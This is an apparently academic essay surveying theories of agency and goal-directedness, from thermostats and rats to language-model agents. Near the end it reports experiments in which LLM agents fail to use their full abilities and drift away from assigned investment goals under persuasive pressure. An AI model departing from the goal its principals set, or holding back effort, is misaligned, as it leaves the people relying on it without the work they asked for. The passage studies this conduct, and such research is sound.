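Suppose somebody replaces a heater with a cooler and leaves the thermostat alone. When the room gets cold, the thermostat turns on the cooler and makes the room colder. It will never learn to do otherwise, so it fails the test. But its designers would have made it differently if they had known about the cooler. Kenton and colleagues conclude that the thermostat is an agent only together with the process that created it. Similarly, they count the process of training a program with rewards as an agent, but generally not the finished program, because it no longer changes its policy.

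Kenton and colleagues don't discuss reflexes, but the same reasoning applies. Someone who touches a hot pan pulls her hand away before she has time to think. If pulling away pressed her hand harder against the pan, she would still do it, at least the first time. Over many generations, natural selection would probably have favoured a different response. The reflex therefore fails the test by itself, but passes if we include its evolutionary history.

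Whether the history should count depends on what we want to know. Kenton and colleagues want to detect goal-directed behaviour, and in simple systems much of that behaviour comes from whatever made them. That is a good reason to study how an AI system was trained. But if the question is which system is the agent, including the history makes far too many things count. A plumber who cuts a stone to block a pipe would have cut a bigger stone for a wider pipe, so the stone and the plumber together pass the test. This doesn't make the stone an agent, and we already knew that the plumber was one. In the case of the reflex, a population adapts over many generations, not any individual animal. To count as an agent in its own right, a system should adapt within its own lifetime.

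On this stricter reading, the bacterium is a mixed case. If its swimming depends on its metabolism, it would probably swim differently once sugar stopped feeding it. But if the effects of runs and tumbles were somehow swapped, it would presumably keep its old routine and do badly. Likewise, a robot vacuum cleaner meets the standard for a given change only if it can correct for that change, for example by noticing that somebody has swapped its wheel motors. A company easily meets the standard for changes in its market.

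Language-model agents are harder to classify. Their weights usually stay the same while they work, so they resemble the finished programs that fail the test. But if somebody tells one that a familiar command now deletes files instead of copying them, it will probably stop using that command. Its policy has changed if "policy" means how it goes about the present task, but not if it means the complete rule from observations to actions, because the warning is then just another input. Kenton and colleagues note that humans can easily be told in words that their actions have new consequences. It would be odd to count this as evidence of agency in humans but ignore it in language-model agents.

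### Is agency relative to a frame of reference?

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) argue that whether something is an agent always depends on choices that the observer makes, which they call a reference frame. They take the three conditions that Barandiaran and colleagues proposed, split the one about norms in two, and argue that each of the four results depends on such a choice:

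- *Boundary.* The physicist Niels Bohr observed that a stick can count as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing.
- *Source of action.* On the causal test, the answer depends on which variables are in the model. As Kenton and colleagues concede, if the model leaves out the cheese, the mouse's position will look like its goal.
- *Goals.* We could say that a broken thermostat stuck at 20 degrees has the goal of setting the temperature to 20, or that a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. A utility function that gives every outcome zero is consistent with any behaviour at all.
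- *Adaptation.* A fixed rule that responds differently to different inputs is adaptive if any change in output counts, but not if the rule itself has to change.

Abel and colleagues describe their argument as philosophical and leave a formal definition of a reference frame to later work. They show convincingly that we have to make some choices before we can classify anything. But they call those choices arbitrary, which doesn't follow, since the model that includes the cheese correctly predicts what the mouse will do when the cheese moves, and the model without it does not. They also don't discuss Barandiaran and colleagues' proposal for drawing the boundary in a way meant to be independent of observers. The comparison with physics is also incomplete so far. Speed depends on a frame of reference, but physicists have exact rules for converting between frames, and some quantities are the same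 in all of them.

The point about goals is harder to answer because a mathematical result supports it. In *Formalising the intentional stance 1*, McGregor, timorl and Virgo (2024) imagine an observer who knows how a system would respond to every possible sequence of inputs. The observer interprets the system by inventing an environment that sometimes produces a success. This environment represents both what the system believes about its surroundings and what it wants. It need not resemble the real one, since the system may be mistaken. An interpretation fits if the system's behaviour gives it the best possible chance of at least one success in the invented environment.

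Every system fits at least a trivial interpretation in which nothing it does makes any difference. McGregor and colleagues also prove that for any deterministic system, meaning one whose behaviour involves no chance, there is an interpretation on which its actual behaviour is the *only* optimal one. They do this by imagining an environment in which the system can never succeed once it does anything other than what it actually does. The lectern, for example, can be interpreted as staying still because it believes that moving would make success impossible.

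Such strained interpretations don't break down as the system receives new information. If an interpretation fits at one moment, an updated version of it fits at the next. The update follows Bayes' rule, except that the system must also assume that it hasn't succeeded yet. Even if it has probably already succeeded, it should act as though it hasn't, because its action can make a difference only if it hasn't.

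So we cannot identify agents just by asking whether their behaviour is optimal for some goal. In a companion paper, *Formalising the intentional stance 2* (2025), McGregor and colleagues say their work "calls into question" whether the approach Orseau and colleagues take can, in principle, distinguish agents from non-agents.

The theorem undermines any test that lets the observer attribute any goals and beliefs to a system. It undermines Orseau and colleagues' experiment less, because that experiment allowed only four goals and compared explanations based on them with mechanical ones. McGregor and colleagues acknowledge that their framework provides no way to tell which interpretations are better, and that Dennett thought the intentional stance much more productive for some systems than for others. They suspect that an answer may come from studying systems with limited memory and other cognitive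 constraints.

Dennett's reply about the lectern still seems right. We can say that a system believes it must do exactly what it does only if we already know everything it does, so the interpretation predicts nothing new. But the hypothesis that a mouse wants cheese predicts what it will do in mazes that nobody has built yet. Whether those predictions come true depends on the mouse, even though an observer has to choose to ask about the cheese. None of these tests directly examines how a system produces its behaviour, so a system that plans every move and one that looks up the same moves in an enormous table would get the same verdict.

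## Does an agent need a particular internal structure?

In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block, in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, argued that whether behaviour is intelligent depends partly on how a system produces it. His example was a machine that could hold a sensible conversation with anyone by searching a list.

### A machine that looks everything up

Block imagined a team of programmers listing every typed conversation of up to an hour in which one side's replies are all sensible. The list would be enormous but finite, because English has a finite number of words and people can type only so many in an hour. To keep the replies consistent, the programmers might write what a particular person would say, such as Block's Aunt Bertha. When somebody types a sentence, the machine finds the conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and types its second sentence. After the person replies,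 the machine finds the conversations that begin with those three sentences, and so on.

The machine would reply sensibly to anything, but Block concluded that it "has the intelligence of a toaster". If it makes a clever pun, one of the programmers thought of it. Similarly, someone could play two chess grandmasters at once by copying each one's moves against the other, and we would think he was brilliant until we learned how he did it.

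Block argued that a machine with general abilities to learn and solve problems would have its own intelligence, whoever built it. He was replying to the objection that any machine owes its intelligence to its programmers. He also allowed that Martians could be intelligent even if their minds worked very differently from ours. His argument rules out some ways of producing intelligent behaviour but doesn't require any particular one.

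The machine is also impossibly large. Block roughly estimated that it would need 10^1500 conversations, more than the number of particles in the universe. He answered that a definition of intelligence has to hold in every conceivable case. That is a good answer to someone who defines intelligence by behaviour, but behaviour can still be good evidence of intelligence in practice. *Agency cannot be a purely quantum phenomenon* (Adlam, McQueen and Waegell, 2025) argues that no realistic agent could rely on such a table. An agent deciding between walking and taking the bus would need an entry for every combination of weather, delays and goals. Representing general facts, such as that rain makes walking less attractive, is far more feasible.

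*Behaviorism and psychologism*, a reply to Block, argues that the machine's linguistic behaviour already shows that it lacks intelligence, so its inner workings are not what matters. People do more with language than type, but Block extended the example to a robot, arguing that an intelligent being's senses could distinguish only finitely many inputs in a given time, so a table could cover those too. Such a robot would pass Dennett's test for having beliefs and desires, but on the standard theory of action it would not act intentionally, because no desire causes its movements.

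### The climber who lets go

Davidson pointed out in a 1973 essay that having the right beliefs and desires is not enough either. In his example, a climber holding another man on a rope wants to be rid of the weight and danger, and knows that loosening his grip would achieve this. The thought unnerves him so much that his hands shake and he drops the rope. His desire and belief gave him a reason to let go and caused him to do so, but he did not let go intentionally.

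Philosophers call this a *deviant causal chain*. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes such cases as the most serious problem for the standard theory. Adding an intention between the desire and the movement doesn't solve the problem. The climber might decide to let go in a minute's time, and that decision might make him shake so badly that he drops the rope at once.

A more promising proposal is that the person's attitudes must guide the movement as well as trigger it. A climber who meant to let go would have unwound the rope if it had been wrapped round his wrist, whereas hands that merely shook would not have released it. Davidson doubted that anyone could say exactly what the right kind of causation is. But the proposal suggests testing whether a creature's behaviour changes appropriately when its wants or circumstances change.

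### When the reward turns bad

The psychologists Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson ran a test of this kind on rats in 1981. It is known as *outcome devaluation*. *Stimulus control of habits*, a later experiment, used the following procedure:

1. Train rats to press a lever for sugar pellets.
2. Away from the lever, let the rats eat pellets and then inject them with lithium chloride, which makes them ill. Give a control group a harmless salt injection. Do this on three days.
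3. Bring back the lever, but deliver no pellets, and count the presses.

Withholding the pellets in step 3 is essential because otherwise a rat could learn by pressing that the lever now brings something nasty. A rat that presses less without this experience must be combining two things it learned separately, that pressing brings pellets and that pellets are bad. The experimenters then ran a session with pellets to check that the injections had put the rats off them. In *Effect of the reinforcement rate on goal-directed and habitual choices*, rats worked for two foods and only one became associated with illness, which helps to rule out a general loss of appetite.

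Adams and Dickinson found that rats pressed less after the devaluation. A year later, Adams reported that the effect disappeared in rats given much more training. According to *A Unified Theoretical Framework for Cognitive Sequencing*, later studies show the same pattern in people, who adapt after moderate training but carry on as before after extended training. Psychologists say the flexible behaviour is under *goal-directed control* and the persistent behaviour is under *habitual control*. Gillan, Otto and colleagues (2015), in *Model-based learning protects against forming habits*, note that a driver who now changes gear automatically once had to plan each manoeuvre.

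Computer scientists draw a similar distinction within *reinforcement learning*, which the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science describes as learning how to behave from signals of how good or bad something is. A *model-free* system stores a value for each action and adjusts it after each reward:

new value = old value + α × (reward − old value)

Here α is a number between 0 and 1 that sets how fast the system learns. A *model-based* system stores the probability of each outcome and, separately, how good each outcome is. It calculates the value of an action by multiplying the two for each outcome and adding the results.

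Suppose pressing the lever produces a pellet 80% of the time, and a pellet is worth 10. Both systems eventually value pressing at about 8. Then the pellet's worth drops to −5. The model-based system immediately recalculates the value of pressing as 0.8 × (−5) = −4 and stops pressing. The model-free system still values pressing at 8. If α is 0.1, eating one bad pellet lowers that value only to 6.7, so the system keeps pressing for some time.

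*Devaluation and sequential decisions* treats the psychological and computational distinctions as two accounts of the same thing. *On the Nature and Scope of Habits and Model-Free Control* also finds considerable overlap. The match isn't perfect, because in the older theory a stimulus triggers a habit directly, without any stored value.

An overtrained rat is still an agent. It presses the lever because pressing has been rewarded, and it can presumably still adapt in tasks it has practised less. Likewise, someone who drives to the office by mistake on a Saturday has still driven there. Requiring goal-directed control for every action therefore seems too demanding, though a creature that never had it would be a much more limited agent.

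### Acting for reasons

The philosopher Patrick Butlin argued in 2023 that model-based systems act for reasons. These systems choose actions by representing what each would lead to and how good that would be. Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, quotes Butlin's conclusion that such systems act on "facts which count in favour of their actions, given their goals".

Butlin (2022), in *Machine Learning, Functions and Goals*, set a lower bar for agency itself. He holds that systems trained by reinforcement learning are agents, but that those trained by supervised learning, which copies correct examples, are not. This is because reinforcement learning is sensitive to an output's instrumental value, meaning how much it helps bring about something good later. On this view, a model-free system can be an agent without acting for reasons.

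Dung objects that Butlin has described only goal-directed control. A person's brain may calculate the outcomes of possible muscle movements in ways the person cannot notice or think about, and we would not normally call the results the person's reasons. Dung proposes that a system acts for reasons if it has beliefs and can reflect on its reasons and endorse or revise them. He leaves open whether a system could have reasons without this ability.

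Dung is right that a calculation inside a system need not give the whole system a reason. But requiring reflection would exclude toddlers, who plainly reach for things to get them. The moderately trained rat also seems to qualify as an agent. What it has learned about the pellets affects both what it eats and whether it presses the lever, so the information is available to the whole animal.

### How a company makes up its mind

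In *Group Agency* (2011), the philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit define an agent as a system that represents its surroundings, has motives, and can act on both. Unlike a rat, which combines what it has learned in one brain, a company has to combine the opinions of several people. List and Pettit explain why majority voting may fail to do this.

Suppose three directors are considering a safety device for their factory. They all agree that the company should buy it if and only if the danger is serious and the device would work.

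| | Is the danger serious? | Would the device work? | Should we buy it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Director B | Yes | No | No |
| Director C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The majority's views are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent, a problem known as the *discursive dilemma*. If the company followed every vote, it would refuse to buy a device that it officially considered both necessary and effective.

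Changing the size of the majority doesn't solve the problem in general. List and Pettit proved that, for connected questions like these, no procedure can meet all of the following conditions:

- It works for any consistent opinions that the members might hold.
- It always gives the group a complete and consistent set of judgements.
- It treats all members equally.
- It settles each question using only the members' opinions on that question, and treats every question in the same way.

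Groups can avoid this problem by giving up the last condition. The directors could vote on the danger and on the device, and base the purchase on the answers. The company would then buy the device even though two of its three directors think it shouldn't. Or they could vote on every question and reconsider an earlier answer whenever they notice a contradiction. In either case the company's view can differ from that of most of its members, which is one reason List and Pettit regard such groups as agents in their own right.

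So a company needs some structure beyond counting votes, but this can be as simple as a rule in its constitution. Under such a rule, whoever decides which questions the directors vote on can sometimes decide the outcome, and consistent judgements have no effect unless someone carries them out.

### From behaviour back to structure

We may have to judge whether an unfamiliar machine is an agent mostly from its behaviour. The mathematician Scott Garrabrant has asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture, though he admits the question isn't well specified. He suggests that such an architecture might be defined as a world model, a goal, and a search for outputs that the model predicts will lead to the goal. Engineers sometimes build such parts deliberately, as in programs with separate stores of beliefs, desires and intentions.

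Block's table seems to be a counterexample, since it has the behaviour without the architecture. Garrabrant replies that perhaps nobody could fill in such a table without using an agent-like architecture. His conjecture therefore requires only that the architecture exist in the program, in its causal history, or in whatever process brought it to our attention. A wasp that repeats a fixed routine also fits the conjecture if evolution counts as a search. This breadth makes the conjecture more plausible but less useful for deciding what is an agent, because the architecture might belong entirely to something else. The causal test had the same difficulty with a thermostat and its designers.

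Some systems have large effects without any planning. A reader's comment on *Clarifying the agent-like structure problem* gives the example of a pathogen spreading through a population. Unless it evolves, immune systems and vaccines will eventually stop it, whereas a planner could look for a way around them. Behaviour seems more likely to reveal a system's structure when the system can reach many goals despite obstacles.

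### Why general agents contain world models

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) proved in *General agents contain world models* that any agent able to reach a wide enough range of goals must have learned a model of how its environment works. This model consists of estimates of the probability that a given action, in a given state, will lead to each possible next state.

The theorem assumes that the environment has a finite number of states and at least two actions, and that the agent can observe the state completely and get from any state to any other. It also assumes that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action, and that these probabilities don't change over time.

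A goal is a state the agent must bring about now, next or eventually. Goals can be combined in sequence or as alternatives, and the *depth* n is the number of steps in the longest sequence. For a robot vacuum cleaner, "clean the kitchen, then the living room, then return to the charger" has depth 3. The agent receives the goal as an input. Its chance of success must be at least (1 − δ) times the best possible chance, where δ is its maximum failure rate. If the best possible chance is 80% and δ is 0.25, the agent must succeed at least 60% of the time.

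Let P be the true probability of some transition and P̂ the estimate that an observer can extract from the agent's policy. For any n greater than 1:

|P̂ − P| ≤ √[ 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) ]

If P is 0.5 and the agent is perfect up to depth 51, the estimate is within 0.1 of the true value. An agent with a failure rate of 0.5 needs a depth of 101 to guarantee the same accuracy. If P is only 0.01, the perfect agent's estimate could be wrong by 0.02, which is twice the probability. So agents with limited abilities may know little about rare events.

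In the proof, an observer offers the agent bets. Suppose a robot's push opens a door 70% of the time, but the observer doesn't know this. The observer asks the robot to push the door ten times, returning to the same spot after each push, and lets it choose between two goals: the door opens at most r times, or it opens more than r times. When r is 6, the chances of success are 35% and 65%, so a perfect agent chooses "more than 6". When r is 7, they are 62% and 38%, so it chooses "at most 7". The observer can work out from this switch that the door opens between about 64% and 74% of the time. More attempts narrow the range. An imperfect agent may switch too early or too late, which widens it.

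Richens and colleagues prove, however, that these probabilities can't be estimated even roughly from the policy of an agent whose goals all concern the next step. For example, an agent choosing between two doors only needs to know which is more likely to open, so the same choice is right whether the chances are 90% and 20% or 60% and 50%.

Another test of the method used an agent in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. The average error fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n, in line with the bound, even though the agent failed completely at some goals and so violated the theorem's assumption about its competence.

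The theorem is stronger than earlier results that fit beliefs and desires to behaviour. Using those, an observer can attribute a world model even to a system that acts at random, whereas this one recovers facts about the real environment. But as Richens and colleagues acknowledge, it shows only that the policy encodes a world model, not whether the agent uses it to plan. An enormous table listing the right action for every history and goal would also satisfy the theorem, because an observer could offer it the same bets.

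The theorem also assumes that somebody else supplies the agent's goals, so it doesn't show that the agent has any goals of its own, would keep one over time, or would do anything if nobody gave it one. It establishes only one of the three parts of Garrabrant's suggested architecture, the world model, and only as information in the policy.

Some definitions of agency require more. Adlam and colleagues require an agent to build a world model, use it to compare possible actions, and reliably take the best one. They cite the theorem, but it supports only the first requirement. *Agency as a functional kind* (2026) similarly treats the ability to model the results of different actions as the essential property of agents. *Agency in Humans and AI* (2026) defines an agent as a system whose internal architecture is capable of agency, which leaves open what that architecture must be. Comparing the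 consequences of possible actions describes deliberation well, but requiring it of every agent probably excludes the bacterium.

### Looking for a map inside a language model

In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for a world model and a plan inside GPT-OSS-20B, a language model whose weights OpenAI has published. The model had to reach a goal square in a maze. It saw the whole maze as text and chose one move at a time. The mazes measured from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15 squares and ranged from open grids to dense mazes with a single route between any two points. The model tried ten mazes for each combination of size and density, ten times each.

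The model made more mistakes as the mazes got harder. On the smallest grids 97% of its moves were optimal, and on the largest 79% were. Rotating or reflecting a maze, or swapping the start and the goal, made no significant difference. This suggests the model was responding to the layout of the maze and not to some accidental feature of how the text looked.

Arghal and colleagues then added a key. In some mazes the model needed it to open a door, and in others it had no use:

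| Maze | Reached the goal | Picked up the key |
|---|---|---|
| Key opens a door on the way to the goal | 100% | 100% |
| Key but no door | 98.9% | 17% |
| Two equally short routes, with a useless key on one | 71.4% | 67.3% |

With two routes and no key, the model reached the goal 75.5% of the time, slightly more often than with the key. When there was a key but no door, 75% of its non-optimal moves took it towards the key. That figure is hard to interpret because a random wrong move would often do the same. The model also picked up the useless key in 17% of attempts, which is clearer evidence of distraction. Arghal and colleagues suspect that the model learned to associate keys with progress in games, and that this association sometimes competed with the goal in its instructions.

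The researchers trained *probes*, small programs that extract a particular piece of information from a network's internal activity. One probe predicted what was in each square of the maze and was right about 70% of the time or slightly more. On average, it placed the model and the goal within two squares of their true positions, but it was poor at recovering walls. A simpler probe was right only 39% of the time on the medium-sized grids, so the information was not easy to read. After the model had reasoned about its move, the first probe's accuracy fell from 75% to 60%.

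Averaged over the grid sizes, 58% of the model's moves that were wrong in the real maze were optimal on the map that the probe recovered. Arghal and colleagues conclude that many failures came from an imprecise internal picture of the maze rather than a lack of goal-directedness. However, an inaccurate map will match some wrong moves by chance, especially in open grids, where two of the four directions are often equally good. Overall, the real maze also predicted the model's moves better than the recovered map did, with 87% of moves optimal in the real maze and 83% on the map. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the probe having to pick one square for the model and one for the goal when the internal picture was less precise.

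Another probe tried to predict the next ten moves all at once, so that it couldn't use its guess about one move to help with the next. It got the next move right 42% of the time using the model's activity from before the reasoning, and 66% using activity from afterwards. For longer plans, it did better with activity from before the reasoning, which let it predict the next five moves exactly in 7.3% of cases. Random guessing would succeed in 0.1% of cases, but that is a weak baseline because routes through a maze often continue in the same direction. The probe found some trace of a plan but couldn't recover most of it.

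A probe can also find information that the model never uses. To test whether the model used the map, Arghal and colleagues replaced some of its internal activity with activity from a maze in which the goal or the model was somewhere else. If the model were using the map where the probes had found it, replacing the activity there should have changed its moves. Replacing it in a single layer did not. The moves changed only when they replaced the activity in every layer at once, either where the model read the maze or just before it gave its answer. Replacing everything the model has computed about a maze is close to showing it a different maze, so this result is only weak evidence that a map guides its choices.

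In all these tests, the model could see the whole maze before every move, so it didn't need to remember it. When Arghal and colleagues hid the parts it had not yet explored, it retraced its steps for no reason, walked into walls and headed for dead ends it had already seen. Its written reasoning was almost entirely about the next move and hardly ever about earlier ones. GPT-5.1-Thinking, a much stronger model, didn't walk into walls but made the other mistakes.

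## What makes a goal the agent's own, and how long must it last?

A language model that heads for the goal square in a maze does so because somebody told it to. Whether reaching the square is then the model's own goal depends partly on what "goal" means, since people use the word for at least four things. A delivery robot can have all four at once:

- *The designer's purpose* is what the makers built the robot to achieve. Here, it is that customers receive their parcels undamaged.
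- *The training reward* is the score that shaped the robot's behaviour while it was learning. Suppose the engineers trained it in a simulated town, where it earned a point for stopping at the right front door.
- *The instruction* is what somebody tells the robot to do today, such as taking a parcel to 14 Mill Lane.
- *The pursued state* is a state of affairs that the robot itself represents and steers towards, even when something gets in its way.

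Suppose only the correct door in the simulated town ever had a doormat, so the robot learned to find the street and then look for a doormat. In the real Mill Lane, number 12 has a doormat and number 14 doesn't. The robot steers round a parked car and leaves the parcel at number 12. The customer at number 14 has no parcel, the robot has not carried out the instruction, and in training it would have earned no point. But it has reached the state it was pursuing. An engineer could check this by moving the doormat to number 10 and seeing whether the robot delivers there instead.

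If the robot crushed the parcel but still reached number 14, it would carry out the instruction and earn its point while defeating the designer's purpose. The reward also usually stops when training ends, so the robot may not be pursuing it, even though it shaped the robot's behaviour.

Of the four, only the pursued state has to be a fact about the robot itself. (A bacterium directs its swimming towards sugar without representing where the sugar is, so it has a goal only in a broader sense.) But a goal can come from outside and still belong to the agent. A human courier goes to 14 Mill Lane only because his boss told him to, yet getting there is his goal until he arrives. Philosophers have two main accounts of what makes behaviour or a desire someone's own, one based on learning and the other on what a person wants to want.

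### Learned behaviour

The philosopher Fred Dretske held that behaviour is a system's own action when learning, and not a designer, has given its inner states their role. Butlin sets out the theory as three conditions:

1. The system has a type of internal state that is correlated with some feature of its surroundings.
2. The system learns to produce a certain behaviour when it is in that state.
3. It learns this partly because of the correlation.

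For example, a bird's visual system enters a particular state when red pellets are in front of it. The bird pecks at some, finds them good to eat, and learns to peck whenever it is in that state. Dretske would say that the state has come to represent red pellets, and that the bird now eats them because it thinks they are there. A thermostat also has an internal state correlated with the temperature, but an engineer connected that state to the switch. By this standard, going to number 12 was the robot's own doing, although nobody wanted it to go there.

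Dennett asked why learning should count when evolution and design do not. One reply is that we would otherwise have to count thermostats and plants as agents. The scarlet gilia, for instance, must have some internal state that tracks the season, because its flowers change colour at the height of summer. Butlin finds this reply unsatisfying by itself. He suggests adding that an agent should be partly independent of what its designers knew, but he doesn't try to settle this. Dennett's objection seems right for animals. A newborn foal that struggles to its feet and goes to its mother has had little time to learn, and it would be odd to deny that it is acting.

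Butlin's own objection is that Dretske's conditions are too easy to meet. AlexNet, a program from 2012, learned to sort images into 1,000 categories. Pictures of pandas cause a distinctive pattern of activity in it, and it learned to answer "panda" in response to that pattern because the pattern correlates with pandas. It therefore meets all three conditions, yet it isn't pursuing anything. Butlin says that, like a heart, it has a function but no goal.

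What AlexNet lacks, in his view, is sensitivity to what its outputs lead to. *Q-learning*, a common form of reinforcement learning, has this sensitivity. It stores an estimate, Q(s, a), of how much total reward will follow from taking action a in state s. After each action, it moves the estimate some way towards a better one, in proportion to this error:

error = R + γQ(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

R is the reward just received, Q(s′, a′) is the value of the best action in the new state, and γ makes later rewards count for less. Suppose the robot must call a lift, which earns nothing, and then ride up to a customer's door, which earns 10. The estimated value of each action starts at 0, each update moves it by half the error, and γ is 0.9. On the first delivery, the value of riding rises to 5 and the value of calling the lift stays at 0. On the second, the error for calling the lift is 0 + 0.9 × 5 −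 0 = 4.5, so its value rises to 2.25, and the robot learns to call the lift because doing so leads to the rewarded ride.

Butlin counts an output as an action only if it results from a process of this general kind. A program that has stopped learning is still an agent, because its past learning explains what it does now. But a second program that learned only to copy the first one's moves would not be an agent, even if the two always behaved alike. He concludes that language models trained only to predict the next word are not agents, because their outputs during that training don't affect what they see next. Developers now also train language models by reinforcement learning on multi-step tasks, and those models seem to meet his condition.

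If agency depends on history, a perfect replica of an adult human, formed by chance in a swamp, would not be an agent at first. Butlin accepts this, but it is hard to believe, because the replica would immediately act and speak like an ordinary adult. Learning is good evidence that a goal belongs to a system and not just to its maker, but it is probably not what makes the goal the system's own.

### Desires about desires

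A smoker may regard his craving as something that happens to him, even though he learned to smoke. In his 1971 paper, Frankfurt explained this by saying that people have desires about their desires. A person has a *second-order volition* when he wants a particular desire to move him to act, and by wanting this he identifies with that desire. Frankfurt called someone with no second-order volitions a *wanton*. A wanton can reason about how to get what he wants, but he doesn't care which of his desires moves him to act.

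Watson (1975), in *Free Agency*, objected that a second-order volition is just another desire. Adding the smoker's wish not to act on his craving "is just to increase the number of contenders". It doesn't explain why that wish is more his own than the craving, since he could be a wanton about his second-order desires too, not caring which of them prevails. A third-order desire would raise the same problem, as would a desire of any higher order.

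Frankfurt had foreseen the regress and replied that when someone commits himself decisively to a desire, the commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders, and no further question remains. Watson answered that this either cuts off the series arbitrarily or explains ownership by the commitment, which makes the higher orders unnecessary. He added that people usually commit themselves to courses of action, asking first what is most worth doing and only afterwards, if at all, which of their desires they want to act on. This seems a decisive objection to explaining ownership by the order of a desire alone.

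Watson instead distinguished desiring from valuing. A squash player who is losing badly may want to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet without seeing anything good in it. A person's values are the aims and principles that he would say, when calm, define a good life. He can reject some of them because of others, but he can't reject them all at once, because he would have no point of view left to judge from.

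Velleman raised a deeper worry, that if an agent can disown every state that causes his behaviour, an explanation in terms of those states leaves him out. Speaks (2004), in *Velleman's self-referential theory of action*, notes that this can be confusing because some philosophers who say such things believe, as Velleman does not, that agents cause actions in a way that no events could explain. *Agency and Alienation* rejects Velleman's search for an attitude that plays the agent's role, arguing that we should look for the agent in the world she inhabits rather than in the workings of her mind.

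Mele replies that no desire could be the agent. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he holds that a human agent is simply a human being who acts, so no attitude has to play the agent's role. His reply therefore also leaves much less reason to look for one that does.

Part of this dispute comes from an ambiguity in "own". Scanlon describes a disagreement between Frankfurt and Terence Penelhum, who stressed that everything in a person's mental life belongs to him. Frankfurt wanted a stricter sense, in which a person may have a desire that is not really his. The stricter sense matters for freedom and responsibility. But a dog that wants a sausage has no view about whether it should want it, and getting the sausage is still the dog's own goal. For agency in general, it seems enough that a goal guides what the system does through the system's own states. The courier and the robot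 looking for a doormat both meet this standard.

### Goals for now and goals for later

Imagine two delivery robots on the wrong side of a canal from an address on Mill Lane. One always makes whichever move brings it closer to the address, so it drives to the edge of the water and stays there. The other drives away from the address towards a bridge, which makes sense only as a step towards something later. The first robot has the same destination, but it never takes a step that only helps later.

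Most definitions of agency considered so far don't require the ability to turn round. On the standard theory, a passing whim can produce an action. The bacterium responds to the sugar around it now, although Barandiaran and colleagues judge its success by whether it stays alive, a norm that applies for as long as it exists. Dretske's bird gets its reward as soon as it eats. Orseau and colleagues even allow an agent's goal to change partway through a path.

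Butlin's definition requires an agent to produce outputs for what they contribute over a whole episode. He therefore says a system that learns which of several slot machines pays best is generally not an agent, because its choices never change the situation it faces next. That seems too strict, because a person choosing between slot machines is plainly doing something. Butlin could reply that the person has learned in other situations to pursue later goals.

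Accounts of what is special to persons require more. Watson counts people's "more or less long-term aims" among their values. Bratman appeals to policies about which desires to treat as reasons, partly because such policies help make someone the same agent over time. These requirements are plausible for governing one's own life, but not for simple actions such as scratching an itch.

Even a brief action needs a goal that lasts until the action is over. Someone who reaches for a biscuit and finds the lid of the tin stuck will usually pull harder. If his goal had vanished at the first tug, he would no longer be trying to do anything. How long a goal must last depends on the task. A language-model agent repairing a large program may need to keep its goal for hundreds of steps.

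### Having an ability and using it

A system can fail at a task because it lacks the ability or because it doesn't use the ability it has. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, tried to separate these. They define goal-directedness as the tendency to use one's resources and abilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as:

GD = (actual performance − random performance) / (best performance with the same abilities − random performance)

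Each term is an average. Suppose a model is asked to build the tallest tower it can from two blocks. Choosing blocks at random would give a tower of 15 centimetres, full use of the model's abilities would give 17, and its actual towers average 16. Its goal-directedness is (16 − 15) / (17 − 15) = 0.5. A model with weak abilities can still score 1 if it uses them fully, whereas MacDermott and colleagues' measure would score it lower for performing badly.

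To find out what each model could do, Everitt and colleagues split larger tasks into parts. In one task, they gave the model blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres tall. It could measure them as often as it liked, but each measurement had a random error of about 10%. In one test, the model only had to estimate the height of a single block. In another, it had to choose the two tallest blocks and stack them. They used its errors in the first test to simulate how tall its towers would be if it measured just as carefully in the second.

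Every model took fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro, for example, measured each block once and wrote that it should probably take several measurements, but didn't. Most models fell short of full goal-directedness. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. When they had to plan and build two towers despite random disturbances, neither performed perfectly, but both scored very high on goal-directedness because they did about as well as their abilities allowed. GPT-4o built towers almost perfectly when that was its only task, but did no better than the others on the full task.

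The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four main tasks, which suggests that the score reflects a fairly stable property of each model. Gemini 2.0 Flash performed better when told to "really go for it" and worse when told that its answer didn't matter, but even with encouragement it fell well short of its full ability.

The method assumes that a model tries harder on a small task than on a large one. If it holds back on both, the method will underestimate its abilities and overestimate its goal-directedness. A low score is also ambiguous because, as Everitt and colleagues point out, developers may have trained the models to keep their answers short and finish promptly, which conflicts with measuring a block twenty times. A person who stops measuring because he is tired still has the goal of building a tall tower, along with other goals.

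### Goal drift

Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, studied how well language-model agents keep to a goal over time. Each agent managed investments for an imaginary firm and was told either to maximise profits or to minimise the carbon emissions of the companies it invested in. It then received emails and news stories that argued for the opposite goal but didn't order it to change. *Goal drift* is the tendency to depart from the original goal. If an agent put 80% of its available budget into shares that suited its original goal without this pressure and 60% with it, its drift score was 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2.

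When the goal was stated without emphasis, agents told to maximise profits had drift scores between 0.51 and 0.93, and agents told to minimise emissions had scores between 0.25 and 0.37. Stressing that this was the agent's "one and only goal" greatly reduced drift. In a harder test, agents were told to pursue profits temporarily and then switch to reducing emissions. In 240 runs, Claude 3.5 Sonnet never bought the wrong shares after the switch, though it sometimes failed to sell a few it already held. GPT-4o mini drifted substantially after only 16 steps of pursuing profits.

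Arike and colleagues suspected that agents drifted because they were copying the pattern of their own earlier behaviour. When they replaced the temporary phase with meaningless filler of the same length, most of the drift disappeared, so distance from the instructions was not the main cause. When they kept the incoming messages but replaced the agent's replies with random strings, drift increased with the number of such replies. This is weaker evidence than it looks, because an agent that copies gibberish can't trade at all and gets the maximum drift score whatever its goal. Most of the correlations in this test were also not statistically significant.

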